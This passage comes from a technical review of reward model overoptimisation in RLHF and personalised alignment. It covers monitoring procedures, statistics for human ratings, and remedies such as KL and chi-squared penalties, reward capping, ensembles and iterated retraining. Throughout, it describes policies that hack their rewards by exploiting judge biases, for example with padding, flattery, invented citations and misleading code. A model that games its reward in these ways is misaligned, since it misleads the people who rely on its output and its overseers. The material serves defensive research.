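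A reward model can also score well overall and still have a narrow, serious defect. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models deliberately corrupted by fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Two of them preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of held-out pairs, yet their overall scores fell by less than 5.5 points and stayed above that of an uncorrupted reward model built on Qwen. Predictors other than benchmark accuracy have not solved the problem either. Wang tested one such predictor blind on three new judges, and the result was inconclusive.

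### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three answers, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The order may be perfect, but the gaps are so small that training would barely favour one answer over another. If the reward model also gives a score of 50 to an answer the policy never writes, multiplying every score by 100 would not help, because developers usually rescale rewards to a standard range, which would shrink the gaps again.

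In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the scores across responses the policy is likely to write to one prompt, averaged over prompts. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, that training can be arbitrarily slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate model can train the policy faster because it scores one good response far above all the others.

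To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. One of the six was the gold reward itself with the gaps between scores compressed, so it ranked every pair correctly but had the lowest reward variance. Training with it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across the six, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The researchers built the compressed model specifically to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not typical of reward models in general.

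A reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies beat training directly on the gold reward. But with long enough training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained on more accurate reward models tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence. A developer who compares reward models after a short run may therefore pick one that leads to fast learning but early overoptimisation.

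A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose responses are used to test it. A reward model trained only on other models' responses was 76% accurate on such responses but 59% accurate on the policy's own. One trained only on the policy's responses was 63% accurate on other models' responses and 66% accurate on the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the first improved the policy slowly and tended to cause reward hacking. When they repeated the comparison with several policies and four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the policy. Developers therefore cannot rely on a single leaderboard to choose a reward model for training. Best-of-n is simpler in this respect, because a perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best response, however small the gaps between its scores.

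### Predicting results for personalised rewards

Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on their personalised benchmark correlated with downstream performance at 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, but they used a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters. They ran PPO without a KL penalty and had an LLM judge score the responses from 0 to 1 using each user's rubric.

With only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Ma and colleagues describe their rankings as statistically robust, but their confidence intervals are for each reward model's accuracy, measured on hundreds of pairs, not for the correlation. The result also depends heavily on one model, the least accurate of the six, which has 1.8 billion parameters and an average accuracy of 54% but came second in both tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Six models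 are too few to tell whether the benchmark is a good predictor with one exception or a poor predictor.

The raw scores show more clearly that the effect of a reward model depends on the optimisation method. Before optimisation, the policy scored 0.14 on average. Best-of-16 raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23 with every reward model. PPO raised it to 0.33 with the two best, but lowered it to 0.09 and 0.08 with two others. The worst result came from a 20-billion-parameter reward model that was more accurate on the benchmark than the 1.8-billion one. A developer who had tried the two reward models that lowered the score under PPO only with best-of-16 would have concluded that both were safe.

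A larger comparison found almost no relationship between ranking responses well and writing good ones. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, start from a practical constraint. Training a separate policy for every user is too expensive, and they consider best-of-n too slow, so they use reward-guided decoding. One policy serves everybody, and at each step of writing, the system takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest

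log probability + λ × personal reward

where λ sets the strength of the personal reward. They compared seven or so personalised reward methods with several non-personalised ones on three datasets. Besides ordinary reward accuracy, they measured "policy accuracy", which is how often the combined score above is higher for the response the user preferred.

On Reddit summaries, the Kendall's tau between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. The order of methods was therefore the same on both measures for only 54% to 66% of pairs. One method had a reward accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of 50% to 55%, below the 62% to 65% of the policy with no reward. LoRE did well on both measures, with a reward accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%.

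On the PRISM data, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29, and an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices was more accurate than every personalised one. This comparison used only one test pair from each of 139 users, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Noise of that size would partly hide any real relationship. On the full test set, the ordinary model was still the most accurate, but it beat the best personalised one by less than 2 points.

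With the third dataset, Pref-LaMP, researchers can check what the system writes. It pairs the abstracts of researchers' papers with the titles they chose, and the system has to write a title from the abstract. Rezk and colleagues scored these titles with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the real title on a scale of 0 to 100. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, a pooled reward model with 85% accuracy and LoRE with 66% both scored 45.1, barely above the 44.9 that the policy scored with no reward. The reward with the highest policy accuracy (78%) scored only 36.4. Across all the methods and policy sizes, neither kind of accuracy had a tau above zero with ROUGE-1.

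Giving the policy eight of the user's earlier comparisons as examples worked better, if the policy was large enough. These were chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new abstract. The table gives ROUGE-1 for each policy size.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Best reward-guided method | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
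| Eight random examples | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Eight similar examples | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the examples made the titles worse. At 3 billion parameters and above, both kinds of examples beat every reward-guided method, and at 7 billion the similar examples led by 2.9 points.

These results are stronger evidence against reward-guided decoding than against personalised rewards themselves. Most reward models learn to score complete responses, so their scores for partial ones may mean little. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a method designed to score individual tokens had the same problem. Rewards of very different accuracy gave almost identical results, and the most likely explanation is that they hardly changed what the policy wrote.

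Pref-LaMP is also a limited test of taste. The rejected title in each pair is the real title of another paper on a similar subject, so a reward model can often choose correctly by matching title to abstract, without using any information about the researcher. Scoring by word overlap penalises a differently worded title that the researcher would have liked just as much. The researchers did not rate any of the titles.

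### Watching a training run

No score available before training reliably predicts overoptimisation, so a developer has to look for it as it happens. A practical procedure has six steps.

1. Before training, set aside prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy will train on, and save the starting policy's response to each. Choose a second judge built from a different base model and different data.
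2. At regular checkpoints, have the policy answer these prompts. Record the proxy reward, the second judge's verdict and the KL divergence from the starting policy.
3. At some of these checkpoints, ask people to choose between the new response and the starting policy's without knowing which is which. For a personalised policy, these people should be the users.
4. Plot the second judge's verdicts and the human choices against proxy reward, to see whether a higher score still brings better responses. Plot them against KL too, to compare the run with others that use the same method.
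5. Read the responses with the highest proxy reward, and those on which the reward model and the second judge disagree most.
6. Stop when the human measure turns down or stops rising, and go back to the best saved checkpoint.

Detecting a fall in quality after it has begun is early enough, because the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. The extra training wastes some computing but does not harm users.

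Reading the top-scored responses takes little effort and can expose a flaw that an average does not show. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If one in ten of the top-scored responses has a flaw like this, someone who reads 30 of them has a 96% chance of seeing at least one.

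The spread of the rewards is another signal that is easy to compute. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) warns that choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward can select a policy that keeps writing near-identical sentences, and recommends tracking the mean and standard deviation of the rewards to decide when to stop training. A shrinking spread is a reason to look at the responses, but both numbers come from the proxy, so they can't show whether quality has fallen.

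### How many human ratings are enough?

Suppose a developer collects 400 human comparisons at each of four checkpoints, one for each held-out prompt. All the numbers here are invented.

| Training step | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Second judge prefers new response | People prefer new response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.8 | 58% | 56% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.4 | 64% | 60% |
| 300 | 9 | 1.9 | 67% | 57% |
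| 400 | 14 | 2.3 | 69% | 51% |

The difference between two of these percentages from human raters has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the fall from 60% to 57% could easily be chance, and the developer should continue or collect more ratings. The fall from 60% to 51% is 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence that quality has dropped. The developer should then stop and go back to step 200, or perhaps step 300.

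Comparing two checkpoints directly takes fewer ratings than comparing each with the starting policy. If the checkpoints were equally good, people would choose the later one half the time. The table shows how many comparisons are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the later checkpoint is worse, at the 5% significance level.

| True share who prefer the later checkpoint | Comparisons needed |
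|---|---|
| 45% | 780 |
| 40% | 190 |
| 30% | 50 |

Halving the size of the drop roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Careless rating also increases the number needed. If raters made a fifth of their choices at random, with equal odds for each response, a true rate of 40% would be measured as 42%, and the developer would need about 300 comparisons instead of 190.

Repeated checks also cause false alarms. When nothing is wrong, ten independent checks at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a developer should confirm an apparent fall with fresh ratings. The developer also needs to collect fresh ratings for the checkpoint that looks best, because the highest of several noisy results is probably a little too high.

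If a policy is trained on one person's reward and that person compares one pair of responses a day, detecting a fall to 40% would take more than six months, and detecting a fall to 45% would take over two years. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that limited and narrow feedback makes personal rewards more prone to reward hacking. The policies that most need checking may therefore be the ones with the fewest ratings available to check them.

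A developer could instead collect a few comparisons from each of many users, find the KL divergence at which quality usually peaks, and stop training every user's model there. This protects the average user but can miss harm to a minority. If 2% of users went from indifference to always preferring the earlier checkpoint, the overall share choosing the later one would fall from 50% to 49%. Detecting that drop would take nearly 20,000 comparisons.

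### False comfort from a second judge

A second judge, used in place of people, can score thousands of responses at every checkpoint for very little money. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the training reward model's score and a held-out reference model's score as the measure of overoptimisation, but this gap leaves out errors that the two models share. In the invented run above, the second judge's approval was still rising at step 400, although human approval had been falling for 200 steps.

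In the earlier example of a judge that adds half a point for mentioning a user's attributes, optimisation raised the share of such responses from 5% to 89%. If the second judge has the same bias, its average score rises by 0.42 points with no benefit to users. Scoring more responses would make this rise look more certain, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias.

In the extreme case, a reward model judges responses that its own scores helped to select. Rezk and colleagues had each reward model compare the titles it had guided with those the policy wrote unaided. With the 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model picked the titles it had guided 100% of the time, although they overlapped less with the real titles than the unaided ones did (43.3 against 44.9). The pooled reward model picked its own 99.9% of the time, although their overlap was only 0.3 points higher.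 Rezk and colleagues suggest that this circular test explains some earlier claims that reward-guided decoding works.

Checking a policy with a different model from the judge it was trained against is better than reusing that judge, but the new model may share some of its blind spots. In Zhou's maths experiments, when a policy was trained against one judge, its wrong answers also became more convincing to judges from other model families. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly notes that combining several reward models makes them more robust but does not fully remove the blind spots a policy can exploit.

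A developer can test whether two judges share a bias before training starts. For example, they could take 100 responses, add a phrase such as "given your interest in cycling" and nothing else to each, and have both judges and a group of users score the two versions. If both judges give higher scores to the versions with the phrase and users don't, the second judge can't be used to detect overuse of such phrases. The same test works for length, flattery and apologies, but it can't find biases that the developer hasn't thought of.

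Human ratings can also share the reward's bias, as they did in OpenAI's user trials of the failed GPT-4o update. So at least some of the held-out ratings should come from people who judge the advice on the user's behalf and have enough time and information to check it.

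## Which general remedies work, and how far?

General remedies make overoptimisation slower or milder, but none reliably removes it. The simplest is to stop optimising early. Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses lets a developer optimise further, and works best when the old comparisons stay in the training data. Capping the reward can prevent a collapse in reinforcement learning but makes no difference to best-of-n. Combining several judges reduces only the errors they don't share.

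### Stopping early and penalising distance

With early stopping, the developer saves checkpoints during training, measures their quality and keeps the best one. The KL penalty in the standard training objective works without these measurements. The policy moves away from the starting model until moving further would add as much penalty as proxy reward, and then it stabilises.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty does anything that early stopping doesn't. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty strength. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, so it had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance, the penalty also raised the proxy reward without a measurable gain in gold reward, which widened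 the gap between the two. The researchers had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training.

PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

Early stopping can take hundreds of human comparisons. The penalty requires none during training, but the developer has to choose β in advance, and a β that is too small lets the policy go past the peak.

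Both remedies work best when quality rises before it falls, which it didn't in Wang's maths experiments. A KL penalty also gives little protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can get a very high proxy reward without moving far from the reference policy.

### A penalty that grows faster

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. A response that training has made 100 times as likely therefore counts as 4.6 in the KL average and 99 in the chi-squared one.

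The change of penalty alters which policy is best. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With a chi-squared penalty, the factor grows in a straight line:

factor = (reward − λ)/β, or zero if the reward is below λ

Here λ is a threshold that makes the new probabilities sum to one.

In the harmful proxy example invented earlier, one response in 100 has a flaw that adds 4 to its proxy reward and subtracts 2 from its gold reward. Suppose a developer sets each penalty so that the average proxy reward rises by 0.96.

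| Penalty | Responses with the flaw | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 1.67 | 10% | 0.07 |
| Chi-squared, β = 1 | 5% | 0.25 |

For the same proxy reward, the chi-squared policy produces half as many flawed responses and gains more than three times as much gold reward. But the developer still has to choose the strength β well, because reducing it to 0.1 would raise the share of flawed responses to 29% and cut the gain in gold reward to 0.05.

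The theoretical argument for the chi-squared penalty is a lower bound on the true reward. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r on the starting policy's responses, and each gain is in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r

For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Suppose a judge's scores follow a bell curve and correlate with quality at 0.3, about the figure that Zhang and colleagues found for personalised responses. Best-of-2 then raises the proxy reward by 0.564 and incurs a penalty of 0.551, so the bound guarantees a true gain of only about 0.04. With best-of-3, the penalty exceeds the proxy gain, and the bound no longer guarantees any true gain. With a correlation of 0.8, it would guarantee a gain up to about 20 samples.

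This guarantee covers the worst case, so optimisation won't necessarily do harm without it. Best-of-16 with a harmless proxy that has the same correlation of 0.3 would still gain 0.53. Laidlaw and colleagues also say that their theorem does not guarantee that optimising with the penalty can improve the true reward. But the theorem does show that a correlation of 0.3 guarantees little by itself.

In one RLHF experiment, training without a penalty cut the gold reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With each penalty at its best setting, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared, so both prevented the collapse and produced a small gain. The difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), so it could easily be due to chance. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the chi-squared penalty seemed to work over a wider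 range of strengths.

For tasks with many steps, it matters more where the developer applies the penalty. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step could stay close to the starting policy's choices while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. With either divergence, penalising changes in the policy's choices alone didn't improve the true reward, but penalising changes in its choices together with the situations it reached did. The distinction makes no difference to a chatbot trained on single responses, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter for models trained on long conversations or tool use.

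### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-n has only one setting, the number of samples, so a developer can't sample more widely without also optimising harder. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this makes it less efficient than it could be. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound its shortfall from a good comparison policy by

C/n + ε√n

C is larger when the starting policy rarely writes responses like the comparison policy's, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the starting policy's responses. Drawing more samples shrinks C/n because the batch is more likely to contain a good response, but it increases ε√n because the batch is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Halving the reward model's error raises the best number of samples by a factor of only about 1.6.

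Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws responses from the starting policy and uses their scores to estimate the threshold λ in the chi-squared formula. It then accepts each response with a probability proportional to its factor. Suppose four equally likely responses score 0, 1, 2 and 5, and β is 4. The threshold is −2, and the method chooses the responses with probabilities of about 13%, 19%, 25% and 44%. Best-of-4 would always choose the response that scored 5, even if that score was a mistake.

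With more samples, this procedure approximates the same target more closely, so the optimisation doesn't get stronger. Huang and colleagues prove that expected quality can't fall below a floor set by β, however many samples the developer draws. Quality that starts above the floor can still decline towards it.

The method was tested on problems with known answers, whereas most experiments on remedies rely on another model to judge the results. The table shows the percentage change in a small model's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, with 8,192 samples.

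| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the smallest reward model, pessimistic selection avoided the loss but produced no clear gain (its margin of error was 0.9 points). With the two largest, there was little loss to avoid. Across these and two other sets of problems, pessimistic selection did better in eight of 12 comparisons, but the margins of error were clearly separate only for OASST on GSM8K. The comparison also favoured pessimistic selection, because the researchers used the best β for each case but fixed n at a very high value. Tuning n might have given much of the same benefit. Huang and colleagues say their theory predicts this for tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, and they expect a larger advantage on tasks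 with finer grades of quality.

Pessimism can't make up for a poor judge. Huang and colleagues also prove that any way of selecting responses has a worst-case shortfall proportional to ε, so only a better reward model can reduce it.

### Capping the reward

Another way to limit optimisation is to change the score before it reaches the training algorithm. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a training reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then flatten. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with a reference response to the same prompt:

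training reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

The training reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the new response to the reference. Moving from a tie to a one-point lead raises it from 0.50 to 0.73, but moving from a three-point lead to a six-point lead raises it only from 0.95 to just under 1.00. The policy therefore gains little from finding responses with extreme scores.

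The cap also makes PPO more stable. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and the critic's errors then cause updates to the policy that are too large.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on a public preference dataset, once without any remedy and once with each of eight remedies. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model with the starting model. The win rates from this comparison are adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation.

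| Remedy | Win rate | MT-Bench score | Length relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.9 | 2.2× |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 | 1.3× |
| Minmax: rescale between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.9 | 1.3× |
| WARM: average the parameters of several reward models | 60.7% | 4.7 | 1.2× |
| LSC: logarithm of a PAR-like probability, with a high reference score | 47.6% | 4.8 | 1.7× |
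| Meanstd: standardise by the running mean and spread | 0.0% | 1.5 | 3.5× |
| Clip: cut off scores far from the running mean | 0.0% | 1.3 | 3.4× |
| Reg: add a penalty when training the reward model | 0.0% | 1.5 | 2.1× |
| ODIN: separate length from quality | 0.0% | 1.4 | 4.1× |

Several remedies gave no protection when judged against the starting model's MT-Bench score of 4.6, and the choice of remedy mattered a great deal. Clip probably failed because its upper limit depends on the running mean and so rises with the policy's scores.

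The comparison has two important limits. Fu and colleagues evaluated each policy after one full pass through the data, so a method whose policy improved and then collapsed scores the same as one that never helped. With early stopping, the methods that failed might have scored much better. The comparison also covers only one setting, in which training without a remedy was unusually destructive.

Minmax, a simple linear rescaling, nearly matched PAR, which suggests that the exact shape of the curve isn't critical. Part of the benefit may come from a stronger effective KL penalty. If raw scores span 20 points, dividing them by 20 changes the best policy in the same way as multiplying the KL coefficient, β, by 20. Fu and colleagues also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate.

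PAR kept its advantage through a second pass over the data, and quality was still high when the training reward flattened. Fu and colleagues suggest using that plateau as a signal to stop training. This signal is convenient, but it comes from the proxy reward, so a developer would need human ratings to confirm that quality hadn't already begun to fall.

PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no critic to stabilise. It has no effect on best-of-n, because it doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. It also doesn't correct a judge's biases. If a judge adds half a point for mentioning the user's hobbies, those responses still get a higher training reward.

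### Using several judges

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. If their errors differ, a response that fools one of them will probably not fool the others. The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores. A cautious developer might take the minimum, or subtract a penalty when the judges disagree:

mean − c × variance

Suppose three reward models score three answers to a tax question, with c = 0.5. All the scores are invented.

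| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Invented citation that fools one judge | 5.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Padding that all three judges overrate | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the invented citation above the correct answer because a single large error is enough to raise its average score. The minimum and the variance penalty reverse that order. But every rule scores the padded answer highest, because the judges agree in overrating it.

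The minimum rule can also be too cautious. An excellent answer with scores of 4.0, 4.0 and 1.0 would lose to the merely correct one because one judge scored it too low.

Adding more judges can't remove errors they share. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, half from an error common to all the judges and half from independent errors. Averaging three judges reduces the variance to 0.67, but no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5. In Zhou's maths experiments, a panel that required approval from three judges from different model families still accepted most of the wrong answers. Personalised judges would share another source of error if they all read the same mistaken profile.

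*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining ensembles with cautious scoring rules. Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that ensembles can reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, as cited in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024). Fu and colleagues describe the remaining problem as correlated errors.

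*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested an ensemble made up of several generations of reward models. Taking the mean of their scores gave no significant improvement over using the newest model alone. The mean and the minimum both did substantially better with larger reward models (160 million parameters instead of 70 million), though even these are tiny by present standards.

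Running several reward models also takes more memory and computation at every training step. WARM avoids this by averaging their parameters into one model, and it was the third-best remedy in Fu and colleagues' results table. But after merging the parameters, the developer can't see when the reward models disagree, and so can't apply a minimum rule or variance penalty.

### Removing known biases

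A developer who knows that a reward model overrates long answers can correct for this directly by estimating how much length adds to the score and subtracting it. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the score of otherwise similar answers. A 500-word answer scoring 2.6 would drop to 1.1, and a 200-word answer scoring 2.0 would drop to 1.4, so the correction reverses their order.

Correcting scores for length is difficult because longer answers are often more informative. Removing all of the association between length and score discards some real information about quality, but removing too little still rewards the policy for padding. The correction may also be wrong for answers much longer than any in the data.

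Other methods design the reward model to separate biases, such as length, from the true reward. ODIN trains two outputs together, one correlated with length and one not, and uses only the second during reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* describes a design by Shen and colleagues in which a small reward model learns the biases and a larger one learns the true reward.

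In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, ODIN produced the longest responses of any method, four times as long as the starting model's, although it was designed to prevent this. A reward that is uncorrelated with length in the training data can still favour long responses of a kind that the data didn't contain. The result comes from one implementation in one setting, so ODIN may do better elsewhere, but a developer should check the trained policy's responses for the bias as well as checking the reward model.

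Correcting for length also does not correct for flattery, apologies or a confident tone. Each needs its own correction, and a developer can only correct biases that someone has noticed.

### Training the judge on its own mistakes

In adversarial training, the developer looks for the reward model's mistakes before the policy can exploit them. The developer searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, asks people to judge them, and adds the bad ones to the training data as rejected examples. The search can use best-of-n, a separately trained policy, or deliberate edits such as adding an invented citation to a good answer.

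Searching this way needs far fewer labels than random sampling. For the harmful proxy above, only one random response in 100 has the flaw, so finding 20 examples would take about 2,000 labels. Among responses chosen by best-of-64, 45% have the flaw, so about 45 labels would be enough.

The method can fix only the weaknesses that the search finds. A policy in training may move much further from the starting model than best-of-64 does and find others. The rejected examples can also make the reward model generalise too broadly, for example by penalising all citations because the invented ones were bad. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* lists targeted retraining among the established approaches, but argues that most defences based on the reward model still let the policy exploit that model's weaknesses during training. Fu and colleagues did not include adversarial training in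 their comparison, so it is hard to say how it ranks against a capped reward or an ensemble.

### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses grow less like the data the reward model was trained on. In iterated RLHF, the developer pauses training, has people compare responses from the current policy, retrains the reward model and resumes.

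Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. Let d be the total distance the policy moves, measured as the square root of KL, and suppose training covers it in k equal rounds. If each round follows the original formula, it contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Adding up k rounds gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Collecting new comparisons over k rounds therefore adds b·d·log k to the gain. With the invented values used earlier (a = 0.6 and b = 0.24), a policy that moves 20 nats in one round gains 1.08. Two rounds would raise this to 1.82 and four to 2.56, since each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.74.

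The prediction assumes that the constants a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that four moves of a quarter of the distance take the policy the whole way. Gao and colleagues note that the formula must fail for very large k, because each round would then be too short for it to apply. They also point out that new comparisons don't change the term containing a, and so don't recover what is lost to random errors in the score.

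Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic test, with four rounds of training and eight repetitions of most designs. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new proxy on these labels. They then optimised a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO and a weak KL penalty.

Collecting new comparisons in repeated rounds greatly reduced overoptimisation. With a single round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold reward after four rounds stayed positive even at high KL, however the researchers combined the data. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

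Keeping all the old comparisons worked best. Using only the newest ones, or a sample of constant size from all rounds, was still clearly better than a single round. Some of the benefit must therefore come from fresher data and some from more data. The designs that kept the amount of data constant are better evidence for the effect of freshness, because four rounds of accumulated comparisons also contain four times as many labels.

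The policy each round started from also mattered. Returning to the original policy was the most reliable choice, even though it discarded the previous round's training. Policies that continued from the last round often failed to recover once they had been overoptimised. In one design, their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters did better, but it couldn't fix the worst cases. A better reward model may not repair a policy damaged by a worse one, so a developer who plans to continue from a round's policy should stop that round early.

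The flattening after three rounds fits a logarithm, because log k rises by 0.69 between rounds one and two but by only 0.29 between rounds three and four. But the experiment doesn't test the formula directly, because the best design returned to the original policy each time, so the distances didn't accumulate, and its growing dataset probably changed a and b.

### When new comparisons make things worse

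Retraining can also reinforce a reward model's errors. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns from, but standard training ignores this influence and only raises the current score. They prove that the influence can be written as an extra term in the reward, and they call the failure that results from ignoring it "alignment collapse". Wang and colleagues similarly claim in their survey of reward hacking that policies and judges that adapt to each other often stabilise their blind spots.

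Gauthier and colleagues' remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term back into the reward. In its simplest version, the correction for a response is

−(score − true value) × sensitivity

where sensitivity measures how much one training step on that response could change its score. The correction lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones. A developer doesn't know the true value, so a practical version estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered a response's score, the old score was probably too high.

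In a small simulation with a known true reward, the standard method approached the best solution and then drifted away from it, while the corrected method reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model greatly improved standard training.

The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, with another copy of Llama supplying the preferences. Qwen3.5-9B compared the final policies on 817 questions that test truthfulness. The version with access to the true preferences beat standard training on 440 questions and lost on 256. The practical version won on 242 and lost on 201, with 374 ties. Gauthier and colleagues report this second result as significant (p = 0.029), but they used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.06. The evidence for the version a developer could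 use is therefore weak.

This doesn't contradict the benefits that Wolf and colleagues found. Their best design kept every old comparison and restarted the policy, so the reward model retained what it had learned from earlier responses. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, the reward model trained on only the 50 most recent examples, and in the Llama experiment only its final layer could change. A developer can reduce the risk of collapse by keeping old data and using a reward model large enough to learn from it.

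New comparisons can't correct the labellers' own mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' study, a policy wrote tangled code that fooled people. People comparing such a policy's latest programs may prefer the misleading ones, and the next reward model will then learn to reward them more confidently. Relabelling works only when the people doing it have enough time and information to recognise a bad response.

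Because the remedies address different errors, developers can combine them. A capped reward, for example, works alongside an ensemble and a KL penalty.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Errors that grow as the policy moves away from the starting model | Quality ratings at several checkpoints | Harm that begins at once |
| KL penalty | The same errors, without ratings during training | Tuning β, and lost gains if it is too strong | Heavy-tailed errors, and biases that take little movement to exploit |
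| Chi-squared penalty or pessimistic selection | High scores for responses that the starting policy rarely writes | Tuning β, and many samples for pessimistic selection | Errors on common responses |
| Capped reward | Extreme scores and an unstable critic | At least one scored reference response per prompt | The order of responses, and so best-of-n |
| Ensemble | Errors that differ between judges | Training and usually running several reward models | Errors that all the judges share |
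| Length or style correction | One known bias | Measuring the bias, and some loss of real information | Biases nobody has noticed |
| Adversarial training | Weaknesses that a search can find | The search and its labels | Weaknesses the search misses |
| New comparisons each round | Unreliable scores for the current policy's responses | New labels and retraining every round | Labellers' own mistakes, and distinctions the reward model can't represent |

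## What can be done when the training signal is one person's preferences?

The best-supported option is to show a capable model examples of what the user likes instead of training on the personal reward. A developer who uses a personal reward can check the facts behind it, blend it with other people's preferences and limit what it is used to decide. Researchers have mostly tested these measures for accuracy, so there is little evidence of how well they work once a policy is optimised against the reward.

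### Why not use one reward for everyone?

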